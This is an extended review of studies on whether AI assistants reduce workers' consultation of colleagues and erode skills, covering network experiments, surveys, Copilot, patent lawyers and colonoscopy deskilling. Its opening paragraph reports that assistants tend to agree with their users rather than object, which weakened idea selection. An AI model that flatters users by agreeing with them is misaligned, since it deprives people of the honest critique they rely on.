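Human partners seem to have been better than AI at judging ideas. Everyone produced five ideas, then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with 37% for people using AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that assistants tend to agree with their users, while a colleague is more likely to object. The AI groups still produced better proposals, because their initial ideas were better.

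### The specialists whom people consulted more

Only one of these experiments was designed to measure a knowledge network. In *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, a working paper, Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues (2026) studied 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Some got a grounded assistant, and the rest worked as usual. After three months, those with the assistant had become more central in both the collaboration network and the knowledge-sharing network, which roughly means they had ties with more colleagues.

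HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI* reports that employees with the assistant gained an average of 7.8 collaboration ties, against 1.1 for the others, and 5.2 knowledge ties, against 0.8. These numbers are secondhand, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The tie counts probably come from a survey, since HCL Review mentions a response rate above 95%, and people who have just been given an exciting new tool may remember more of their conversations.

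The assistant seems to have connected its users to each other more than to other people. Users gained 7.8 new collaboration ties each, while people without the assistant gained only 1.1. Any tie between the two groups would count as a gain for both people. So if the groups were about the same size, the study counted only ties among the 316, and people without the assistant weren't losing old ties at the same time, then at least 6.7 of each user's 7.8 new ties, or 86%, were with other users.

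Why it did so is less clear. The firm trained the users, who may have met at the training or had a new tool to discuss, or may simply have been teammates. *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, another version of the paper, says that the researchers randomised whole teams, whereas the first version's wording suggests they randomised individual members. If whole teams got the assistant, most of a user's closest colleagues also had it, so the experiment could detect changes that Microsoft's could not.

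The two versions also explain the result differently. In one, the assistant frees up time for colleagues, while in the other it works as a translator that helps people with different expertise work together. If the gain comes from free time, a heavier workload could wipe it out, as the planners of Xerox's radio trial feared. Employees with the assistant were already handling more projects, and the increase was largest among sales staff, at about 3.6 more projects each. More projects would also bring more questions for colleagues, even if each project raised fewer than before.

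Technical support specialists became more central as sources of knowledge than sales staff did. The erosion claim predicts the opposite, since an assistant that could search the firm's records should have answered many of the questions people used to take to specialists. If it did, harder questions or questions from new people more than made up for the loss. This fits the rival chain well. But the results compare roles, not levels of experience, so they don't show whether beginners were among those who asked more. They also don't show how much help each tie involved, since a tie could be an hour of explanation or a two-line message.

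### Programmers who worked more on their own

In open-source software, where anyone can read and contribute to the code, the effect on collaboration seems to have been the opposite. GitHub gave its coding assistant, Copilot, free to leading developers on the most popular projects. *Generative AI and The Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2025) compares developers who just qualified for free access with similar ones who just missed out. According to a summary in *Beyond Productivity*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, developers with Copilot did less managerial work and more of their core work, worked more independently, and spent more time on unfamiliar projects.

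These experts were senior people in their open source communities, where much of a project manager's work is reviewing other people's code and answering their reports. When project managers do less of this, newcomers may get less correction. The experts seem to have spent the time they saved on their own code and on exploring, rather than on beginners.

The projects may still have gained. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* found that Copilot raised code contributions per project by 5.9%. People can also work alone more without knowing fewer people. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) compared similar academics who did and didn't use AI for writing. By 2025, the AI users had about 17% more co-authors a year and 36% more solo papers. They chose to use AI, so they may simply have been more ambitious.

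### What the results have in common

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that most research on AI at work has looked at individuals' productivity and that evidence on teams is limited. The five main studies here measured quite different things.

| Study | Main measure | Contact between people | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Problems solved per hour | Fewer requests for a manager | Faster chats during outages |
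| Dillon and colleagues | Time on email, meetings and documents | No clear change | Not tested |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Quality of one proposal | Not tracked after the day | Not tested |
| Büchsenschuss and colleagues | Ties between colleagues | More ties | Not tested |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Developers' activities | More independent work | More time on unfamiliar projects |

The best-supported finding is that an assistant improves the work of people with less skill or practice at a task. Studies found this in customer support at two companies and in product development at a third. The idea that assistants spread tacit skill rests mostly on the study at the first company, the only one with evidence that people kept some of the skill when the tool was off. Later studies have had to supply further evidence of retention by testing what people remember.

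The results on contact between workers disagree, possibly because the settings differ. Open-source developers can choose whom to work with and stop whenever they like, while employees have scheduled meetings and colleagues who expect an answer. It also seems to matter whether an assistant has information about the firm's business and whether whole groups get it. In the two experiments that tracked contact inside firms, employees with an assistant did not soon stop dealing with each other. Surveys that ask workers whether they turn to colleagues less are a useful check on this finding.

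All five studies tested access to an assistant, not routing, since people were free to ignore it. A Chinese medical-device company came closer to routing in 2025, when it required about 5,000 employees to send its internal assistant at least 200 queries a month and fined those who repeatedly fell short. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, read the queries and found that 31% were repeats or unrelated to work. When branches lowered the target to 100, employees sent 30% fewer queries, nearly all of the drop came from these repeated or unrelated queries, and sales per salesperson rose by 7%. Employees had been making up queries to meet the target, which is one more reason not to treat usage figures as a measure of how often the assistant replaces colleagues.

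None of these studies lasted long enough to show whether beginners replaced the experts. The workshop took a day, the network experiment three months and the Copilot trial six. Firms don't like to withhold a tool that seems to work, and Microsoft asked them to keep the two groups separate for only those six months. The tools also change quickly, so a ten-year trial begun with GPT-3 would now be testing a tool hardly anyone uses. One industry estimate is that 60% of contact-centre agents leave every year, so few of the newcomers in a long trial there would remain at the end.

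Participants in the Procter & Gamble workshop had been with the company for about 11 years on average. An experiment that followed new recruits from 2024 until they had as much experience would have lasted until 2035, and the company would have had to keep half of them from using AI throughout.

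## Whether workers now ask colleagues less, 2025 to 2026

There seems to be no count of how many employers have staff take questions to an AI assistant first. The closest data measure how much employees use one. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organisations. (All five researchers work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors.) The amount of text it generated for customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. About half of that growth came from organisations that already had it in June 2025, whose use roughly quadrupled.

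Chatterji and colleagues also looked at 1,764 organisations six months after they adopted it. Trainees and others early in their careers, who have the most to learn from colleagues, sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm.

But heavy use of an assistant is not the same as routing. In a given week, more than half of active users wrote documents with ChatGPT, and nearly half used it for technical work. Many also asked for facts or an overview of a topic, but those requests made up a much smaller share of messages. Outside these organisations, many workers still use AI rarely or not at all. In a 2026 Gallup survey, 30% of US employees used it at work at least a few times a week.

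Surveys about habits come closer to measuring where workers take their questions. The Agile Brand Guide's *AI Is Now First Instinct for 51% of Employees* (2026) takes that figure from a report by the software company Slingshot. Human Resources Director's *AI is starting to outrank managers as workers' first stop for advice* (2026) reports that only one in seven employees trusted AI over their colleagues. Both findings could be right, because people can try the assistant first and still trust their colleagues more.

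### The help-seeker's dilemma

A worker who asks a colleague for help has to admit that she couldn't solve the problem herself. She may look incompetent, and she will owe a favour. Researchers call the choice between getting an answer and avoiding these drawbacks the help-seeker's dilemma. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that AI assistants change both sides of this choice.

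When a worker asks an assistant, nobody thinks less of her and she owes no favor in return. The assistant also reduces what she gains from asking a colleague, whose help is now worth only what it adds to the assistant's answer. Suppose a colleague's answer is worth ten units to her and the drawbacks of asking amount to four, so she asks. If an assistant gives her an answer worth eight without those drawbacks, the colleague can add only two, and she stops asking even though the colleague's answer is still better.

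A worker deciding whether to ask a colleague has to guess what the colleague would add, and she can't take into account a warning she doesn't know exists. Workers will therefore tend to undervalue the part of a colleague's help that an assistant is least able to replace.

Some evidence suggests that fear of judgment and feelings of indebtedness affect how workers seek help. Chow and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which employees asked for help sooner when they had more anonymity. They also cite Zhai and Qu, who found that people felt less indebted when they got help from AI instead of colleagues, and so went back to it for more. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Workers Are Asking AI Agents Questions Over Their Managers* that workers were 17 times more likely to ask an AI agent an obvious question than to ask their manager. In Axios' *AI is making the workplace lonelier*, a communications executive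 says that Google's chatbot "won't judge me or gossip for asking dumb or last-minute questions."

But convenience may matter more than embarrassment. Microsoft surveyed 31,000 workers in 2025 about why they turned to AI instead of a colleague. According to SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026), 42% cited its round-the-clock availability, 30% its speed and quality, and 28% its ideas on demand. People may not like to admit to embarrassment in a survey, but even a friendly colleague isn't always available.

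Assistants may also have made questions to colleagues less welcome. An economist told Axios that AI was becoming "the new Google", and that it was a little annoying to get a simple question that a quick search could have answered. Downes (2026), in *AI can weaken relationships between people*, recalls that when a manager suggested that a colleague help with some coding, the reply was "Just use Claude."

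A beginner who asks a colleague for help may look unresourceful if she hasn't tried an AI assistant, but trying one first may mean having to say so, which can make her look lazy. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes an experiment the software company ran with 961 American knowledge workers. Participants judging identical work rated its author as much lazier if the author had disclosed using AI, and were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend that person for a prominent project. A survey covered in Canadian HR Reporter's *AI makes it harder for workers to admit ‘I don’t know’* (2026) found that AI makes workers more reluctant to admit gaps in their knowledge, and Cawley (2026) reports much the same of younger workers in *Increased AI usage is making younger workers more afraid*.

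Some of this fear may be misplaced. Brooks, Gino and Schweitzer (2015), whom Chow and colleagues cite, found that asking people for advice can make the asker seem more competent. Someone who asks only an assistant would miss the chance to make that impression.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Anthropic's engineers and researchers were among the first to do much of their work with a capable assistant, the company's own Claude. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of them and interviewed 53. Just over half of the survey responses came from notices in internal Slack channels. For the rest, the company messaged 207 people on 20 teams, and 31% of them replied. The interviewees were the first 53 to respond. Nobody answered anonymously, so some may have described their employer's product too favorably, and people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to take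 part.

Staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half used it daily to fix errors in code, and 42% used it daily to understand existing code. Juniors used to ask nearby colleagues for this sort of help. Many interviewees said they now went to Claude first with questions they would once have asked colleagues.

One employee said that 80 to 90% of their questions now went to Claude. But the employee was also asking far more questions than before, so the number that went to colleagues must have fallen by less than 80 to 90%. Suppose someone used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks 30 in all, with 85% going to Claude. That leaves 4.5 for colleagues, a fall of 55%. If the total had risen to 67, colleagues would be getting about as many questions as before.

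About half of the interviewees said they worked with their teams as much as before. Among the others, some liked no longer having to take up a colleague's time, and some missed being needed. One had become 80% less dependent on the team but called the remaining 20% "crucial", which is roughly what the rival chain predicts. A senior engineer was sad that juniors asked fewer questions, but thought the juniors were getting better answers and learning faster. This suggests that fewer questions need not mean less learning, although it is only one senior person's impression.

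These results come from a company that builds AI, where employees are probably more enthusiastic about it than most workers. But the results also date from when Claude was much weaker than it is now. One interviewee still did some tasks alone because Claude lacked information about how the team's code worked, and explaining it took too long. Assistants that can read more of a company's records may have partly removed that obstacle.

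### Two large surveys and who ran them

FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* reports the largest survey on this subject, which covered more than 22,000 employees in ten regions in June and July 2026. Among those who regularly used AI, 74% said they now asked a chatbot questions they would previously have asked a colleague. This is direct evidence of substitution, the first step in the erosion claim. But the figure doesn't show how many questions moved, because someone who asks a chatbot one such question a month counts the same as someone who has stopped asking colleagues altogether.

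The survey also asked about other changes.

| What employees reported | Share |
|---|---|
| They ask colleagues for second opinions less often | 59% |
| Spontaneous conversations have become less frequent | 48% |
| They know less about how colleagues think and approach problems | 46% |
| They find colleagues harder to read professionally | 43% |
| Newer workers get fewer natural chances to build relationships | 38% |

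The 46% figure is the most worrying for knowledge networks, because people need to know how their colleagues think to know whom to ask.

BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed just over 1,000 full-time desk workers in the United States and published the results in *Harvard Business Review* in October 2026. According to SmarterArticles, 83% said AI took the place of a teammate when they needed quick information, and 37% said the same of a routine conversation or check-in. 20% said they habitually went to AI rather than colleagues, but 49% said teammates came to them less often because those teammates went to AI first.

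The last two figures can both be true, because several colleagues may receive fewer questions when one person stops asking. Respondents knew their own habits but could only guess why a colleague had stopped asking. The colleague might have learned the job, changed projects, or found someone more patient to ask.

*AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes another result from the same survey: trust and coordination were at least 20% lower when people turned to AI instead of teammates. The natural reading is that AI reduces the contact that builds trust, but people may also turn to AI because they already distrust their colleagues. Downes suggested, only partly in jest, that those colleagues should treat their coworkers better.

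The survey's results on transactive memory are similarly hard to interpret. Among daily AI users, 71% described their team as highly specialised, compared with 56% of infrequent users. The researchers think that working with a tool that seems able to answer any question gives people a false impression of their team. But the difference may also arise because people in specialised teams use AI more.

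Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. MyIQ, which ran the larger survey, sells intelligence tests and cognitive training, so it may gain customers if people worry about what AI is doing to their judgement. BetterUp sells a platform for developing employees' skills, which it advertises as a way to get more out of AI. That doesn't make their figures wrong, and MyIQ says its findings do not establish that AI directly weakens relationships. But both surveys rely on people's memories of how often they used to talk to colleagues, which few people track.

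Other evidence suggests a smaller change. In the Microsoft trial, people with an assistant did not cut back on email threads or meetings, though quick questions rarely need a meeting. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, coworkers were still developers' most popular source of specific answers, even though few professions use AI more.

### Would you still ask Sam?

Chow and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of AI with an experiment using hypothetical scenarios. They asked 248 American knowledge workers to imagine preparing a presentation due the same day, alongside colleagues they got on with. In each scenario, the participant had done a task either with an AI assistant or without AI. Participants then rated three statements from 1 to 5: that they would value a colleague's feedback on the task, that they would seek it, and that they would use it. The average of the three ratings was their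 help-seeking score.

The 32 scenarios with AI covered every combination of four tasks, two ways of using the assistant (for support or to do the whole task), two kinds of assistant (general or grounded in company records) and two settings (private or visible to colleagues). Another four scenarios, one for each task, did not involve AI. Most participants judged eight scenarios with AI and two without. The researchers removed 16 judgements that took less than ten seconds, which left 2,444.

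Help-seeking was 0.24 points lower on average when the scenario involved AI. This is a modest difference, about a third of the roughly 0.73 points by which answers in pilot data varied for reasons unrelated to the scenario or the person.

The fall differed between tasks. The scores in this table are calculated from the averages and differences Chow and colleagues published, so rounding makes some rows look slightly off.

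| Task | Score without AI | Score with AI | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.41 |
| Getting feedback on a piece of work | 3.91 | 3.65 | 0.26 |
| Getting reassurance about one's own view | 4.05 | 3.89 | 0.17 |
| Searching for information | 3.68 | 3.56 | 0.12 |

The falls in people's willingness to involve a colleague when seeking reassurance or looking something up were too small to distinguish from chance. Without AI, people were almost as keen to involve a colleague in brainstorming as in seeking reassurance, but with AI they were hardly keener than when looking something up. One participant expected better results from the AI than from coworkers. That may be a sensible judgement, since people at Procter & Gamble had better initial ideas with AI, although pairs of colleagues were better at choosing among their ideas.

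The experiment shows that using AI makes people less inclined to involve a colleague after finishing a task, when the colleague might have noticed a problem. It didn't measure how many simple questions now go to an assistant in the first place, because participants had always finished the task without a colleague before they considered asking for feedback. In the search scenarios, they had already looked for the information themselves, with or without AI, so there was little left to ask Sam. The largest drop was for brainstorming, which is open-ended, but this need not contradict the worked example in the first section, in which an assistant takes most of the routine questions and few of the hard ones.

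It made no measurable difference whether the assistant supported the participant or did the whole task, or whether it had access to company records. The second result is surprising, because an assistant with those records should be able to answer more of the questions that people would otherwise take to a colleague. But participants only read a description of the tool and never saw how good its answers were.

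Whether colleagues could see the conversation affected help-seeking more than any other feature of how people used AI. Scores were 0.31 points lower with private use than with visible use. Since the scenarios were split about equally between the two, private use must have lowered help-seeking by roughly 0.39 points compared with no AI, and visible use by only about 0.09. Participants explained that a colleague who could see the conversation wouldn't need the problem explained from scratch and would know that they had already tried to solve it. Shared channels are therefore an obvious thing for employers to try, but this assumes that people are willing to use an assistant in front of their colleagues, and those who like AI because nobody is watching may not be.

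Chow and colleagues conclude that ordinary staff's relationships with colleagues are more vulnerable than managers'. The evidence is thin. In the scenarios with AI, junior staff scored 0.50 points lower than managers, but only 21 of the participants were managers. The comparison also leaves out the scenarios without AI, so junior staff may be less inclined to seek help in general.

The main limitation is that the experiment measures what people think they would do, and people don't always behave as they expect. Participants also saw scenarios both with and without AI, so many could have guessed what the researchers were testing. The researchers accepted only people who used AI at work at least a few times a week and did not distrust it. Workers who distrust it would probably show a smaller drop, because they would still want somebody to check its answers.

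Still, research on real jobs points in the same direction. Chow and colleagues cite a survey by Yu and colleagues of service employees in China, in which those who worked more with AI asked for less help, apparently because they felt better able to cope on their own.

### Newcomers who would rather not ask

Asking colleagues is riskier for newcomers, because colleagues have little else to judge them by. Helen Zhao and three colleagues at the University of Amsterdam surveyed more than 400 people several times, all with less than six months in their organisations. Zhao reports in *AI changes how rookies seek help and adjust at work* that where newcomers took their questions depended partly on what they wanted others to think of them. Those who wanted to stand out as competent tended to ask colleagues, since asking also showed that they were keen, while those who mainly wanted to avoid looking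 incompetent tended to ask AI.

Newcomers who asked AI finished their work faster, while those who asked colleagues formed closer relationships and felt more like they belonged. If this holds generally, anxious newcomers will get through their tasks without building the networks that confident ones build.

Whether the anxious newcomers are worse off depends on what they would have done without AI. Many might have asked nobody and stayed stuck, in which case the assistant has helped them without replacing any conversations with colleagues. However, the sales agents in the experiment described earlier had also been reluctant to ask for advice, and they improved a great deal once they had a reason to ask. An assistant that lets newcomers comfortably avoid asking colleagues could keep them from finding out how useful asking is. Zhao's account doesn't settle this, because it compares different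 kinds of newcomer rather than the same people with and without AI.

Many newcomers will also arrive with habits they formed as students. Hou and colleagues interviewed 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American research universities for *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025). The students ranked the people and tools they turned to for help and described any changes they had noticed among their peers. Some used AI every day as their main source of help. The researchers concluded that AI was eroding students' contact with each other and their learning communities. Seventeen interviews can't show how common this is, and students can lose touch more easily than colleagues who depend on each other's work. But graduates who have rarely asked other people for help with code may not start doing so at work.

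### Helping and teaching because of AI

People can ask colleagues for less help and still have as much contact with them if they offer more help themselves. Chow and colleagues cite research that linked frequent use of AI at work to loneliness, insomnia and drinking more alcohol. The same research found that AI use increased people's need for company, which led them to help their colleagues more.

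The time AI saves may also bring people together. Smashing Magazine's *The “Bug-Free” Workforce* (2026) mostly warns about the conversations that disappear when people ask AI first, such as a two-minute exchange on Slack that turns into 20 minutes at a whiteboard. But it also describes a study in *Harvard Business Review* in which people who used AI to get rid of tedious work reported feeling more connected to their peers, because they had more time away from the keyboard. They also had 15% lower rates of burnout. This is the first evidence here that people spend some of the time they save on each other, as the rival chain requires, although it too relies on self-reports.

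Others rehearse with a chatbot before they talk to someone, rather than using it to avoid the conversation, according to Edwige Sacco, who leads workforce innovation at the consulting firm KPMG. Sacco told Axios there was no data she had seen showing that people interacted less on "the things that matter". People may still be talking as much about those things, but the failed deployment wouldn't have seemed to be one of them.

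AI has also given colleagues something new to teach each other. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 knowledge workers, including people in law, computing and the creative industries. Tips from colleagues had helped them learn to use AI tools. Knowing when to rely on an assistant and how to get good work out of it is partly tacit, and this knowledge seems to spread through the same network as other know-how.

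But the interviewees also removed signs of AI from their work. Some took pride in this as proof of their professional expertise, since a less skilled person would have left the giveaway phrases in. This makes it hard for colleagues to learn from them, because colleagues who don't know that someone used AI can't ask how. The penalty that Atlassian measured gives people another reason to hide their AI use. Xia and colleagues interviewed them in the winter of 2024 to 2025, when the tools were newer to most people, so workers may have less to teach each other about them now.

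### An experiment that counts consultations

Apart from the usage data, these studies all rely on what people say about their own behaviour. In *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, De Stefano and Oseguera (2026) have designed an experiment that records the behaviour itself. They registered their plan in June 2026, before the experiment began, which makes it harder to change what counts as a result after seeing the data.

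Researchers planned to hire 330 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, to complete a real piece of work. A third would work alone and the rest in pairs, and half of each group would have AI. Everyone could consult a supervisor who had information about the firm that no public model would have. The software would log each message, so the researchers could count how often people consulted their partner and the supervisor. They would also sort the exchanges into routine and non-routine, and check whether people asked before drafting their part or only afterwards.

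The pairs also differ in how they earn a bonus. Some earn it for how experts rate the quality of the work, and others for their partner's opinion of them. If AI reduces consultation only in the first group, a bonus based on a partner's opinion can keep people consulting each other.

De Stefano and Oseguera have not yet published results. The work was due to finish on 30 November 2026 and the whole study in February 2027. The experiment should usually detect a change of 0.40 standard deviations or more in how much people consult each other. The fall in Chow's experiment was roughly a third of a standard deviation, so an effect of that size could easily go undetected. The freelancers will also have no history with their partners and little reason to expect to work with them again. They therefore risk little if they stop asking, but they also have no existing network to lose.

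## Whether people learn less when an assistant answers, 2024 to 2026

An assistant could keep beginners from forming a skill or cause experts to lose one. Researchers have to take the assistant away and test beginners to find out whether they failed to learn, and such tests are now fairly common. Finding out whether experts got worse requires comparing their unaided work from before and after the assistant arrived, and studies that do this are still rare.

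### A chatbot and a tutor in one school

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani and colleagues, describes the best-known experiment on beginners, which took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which according to PsyPost covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session they practised problems and then took an exam without help.

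For the practice problems, one group of students had only their notes and textbook. A second group also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions to give hints rather than solutions. The table compares the two AI groups with the first group.

| Help during practice | Practice grades | Exam grades without AI |
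|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

Students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch", in Bastani and colleagues' word, and did worse once they lost it. The tutor version prevented nearly all of that harm, but although its students did more than twice as well in practice as those with a textbook, they did no better on the exam. Practice grades alone would have suggested that both tools taught a great deal. Employers could similarly overestimate how much people learn from an assistant if they judge it by the work people produce with it.

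GPT-4 made many mistakes in mathematics in 2023, so some students may have learned wrong methods from the plain chatbot. A current model would rarely give them wrong methods, but they could rely on it at least as easily instead of solving problems themselves.

### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Employees, unlike students, usually learn in order to finish a piece of work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this situation with 52 programmers. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. The programmers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. One task was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Half of the programmers could ask an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which saw their code and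 could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

Programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. That is 15%, though the paper reports 17%. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations, so roughly three-quarters of the programmers without AI would have outscored the average AI user. The AI group wasn't reliably faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions. However, all 26 people with AI completed the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

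The gap was widest on questions where people had to find the fault in a piece of code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to recognise them. The senior colleague who can skim a long log and stop at the right line presumably learned in a similar way.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns.

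| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts, and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
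| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 33%, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 69%. The average for all 24 was 51%, so the programmers without AI would have averaged about 66 to 68%. People who used the assistant to understand the task therefore seem to have learned as much as those who had no assistant, and the whole loss apparently came from the other 12 people. Asking only about concepts took less than three minutes longer than handing the whole task to the assistant.

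People chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. The groups were also tiny. The results therefore don't show that a company could protect learning just by teaching its staff to ask better questions. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, objected that people were treating the paper as proof that AI makes users slower and dumber. The paper shows that people learned less about one library in one sitting when they could have the code written for them, which supports neither claim.

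Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. Those without AI scored higher at every level of experience, which suggests that experienced people also learn less when they let an assistant handle something new to them.

In one pilot study, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, which gave a stricter warning, about 25% did. A firm that asks trainees to do exercises unaided can probably expect something similar.

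### Three months of patent drafting

A single session can't show whether people catch up later, or whether small losses add up. Other short experiments also tend to find that skill doesn't carry over to work without the assistant. For *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran an experiment with 573 participants in which consultants at the Boston Consulting Group did data-science tasks outside their expertise. Those with ChatGPT did better on all three tasks but were no better at answering technical questions without it afterwards. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, some of them with an assistant. After the researchers took the assistant away without warning, the people who had used it did worse than the others and gave up on more problems.

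Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, followed professionals for much longer, randomly giving some of 133 American patent lawyers a custom AI tool for three months. Independent attorneys scored the lawyers' work without knowing who had the tool. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that lawyers with AI wrote drafts that were 0.34 standard deviations better after ten days and 0.38 better after 90. Juniors improved the most.

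At the end, all the lawyers reviewed a patent application without AI. Seniors who had used the tool for three months did better than seniors who hadn't. Juniors showed no average gain, but had more good results and more poor ones. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, by two members of the team, describes this as a benefit that depends on seniority. Autor went further in Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, and warned young professionals to "beware of the illusion of competence".

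The evidence about juniors is much too thin for that warning. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, reports that only 24 juniors took the unaided test, and only seven of them had worked without AI. With groups of 17 and seven, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.9 standard deviations in either direction. The trial would probably have missed a gain among juniors as large as the seniors' 0.45 standard deviations, or an equally large loss. Google paid for the study and supplied the tool, and the firms already did patent work for Google. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed every part.

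Law students who used AI early in a legal problem seem to have done better on later work without it, according to *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* from the American Arbitration Association. Midwest Frontier AI describes the study as a randomised trial with about 100 second- and third-year students at the University of Minnesota.

Researchers have to give up random assignment to study effects over years. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and competitions, from 2018 to 2025. He could not see who used AI, so he looked for traces it might leave, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users who showed this pattern more strongly by one standard deviation gained about 18 fewer rating points, which is 6% of the average gain.

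People who had qualified for elite contests that forbid AI showed no clear loss. Among them, those who took up programming in the AI era and shifted furthest towards this pattern were on teams that tended to score higher in the contest, though that result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. Yao's explanation is that qualifying rounds filter out people who let AI do their practice for them, leaving those who practise with it. This fits the split in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. But 6% is a small loss, and the pattern had begun to spread before ChatGPT, so it may partly reflect other changes in how people practise.

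### Whether endoscopists got worse

The most-cited evidence that AI causes experts to lose a skill comes from colonoscopy. A doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. Afterwards the doctors still did some examinations without it, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).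 If the patients were similar, the doctors were missing an adenoma in about one more patient in 17. Because the doctors were experienced, this would be deskilling in the strict sense.

The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and it had no comparison group of centres that continued without AI. The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) concludes that this design cannot establish that AI caused the fall.

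Changes in the patients' age or sex probably don't explain the fall in the detection rate. Older people and men have more adenomas, so a younger group, or one with more women, would lower the rate. But after adjusting for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower once the doctors had been exposed to AI, according to figures reported by the HMP Global Learning Network. The raw rates imply odds 27% lower, so the adjustment made the decline slightly larger. The patients could still have differed in other ways, such as why they were referred.

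Workload is harder to dismiss. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, against 795 in the earlier one, and tired or hurried doctors see less. The later examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% that the doctors had managed alone. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI made up for, or something else in those months was making everyone's results worse.

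Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have looked less carefully because they were used to waiting for the system to mark the screen. Budzyń and colleagues wrote of an effect on "behaviour". Such a habit would matter just as much to a patient, but it is probably easier to reverse than a lost skill.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, calls a study by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal" that doctors learn from working with detection systems. The senior patent lawyers also improved. So far, the claim that AI makes experts worse rests largely on one before-and-after comparison, and a busy winter could partly explain its result.

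### Managers who ask a chatbot first

In 2026 the concern spread to managers' judgement. Dirk Lindebaum of the University of Bath and his colleagues argue in the *Academy of Management Review* that managers who rely on generative AI risk "epistemic deskilling", a gradual loss of the ability to make good decisions. Dunham (2026) reports in *AI can solve the problem. But what happens to the manager?* that Lindebaum sees the danger especially when managers ask a chatbot for ideas instead of thinking them through with colleagues, or ask it to solve a problem instead of talking to the people involved. Time pressure makes both more likely.

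This is closer to the erosion claim than the school and programming experiments are, because the manager loses a conversation as well as some practice. Someone who talks to the two people in a dispute may find out that a third person caused it, but a chatbot can work only from the manager's description, which may be wrong.

But the journal publishes theory, and the article predicts what is likely to happen without measuring managers' decisions before and after they took up AI. One of its premises also looks too strong. Lindebaum told Dunham that AI "can only capture knowledge that has been codified", but the support agents' assistant had picked up unwritten methods from records of the best agents' chats. The premise would still hold for knowledge that leaves no record, which may well describe much of what a good manager knows about her staff.

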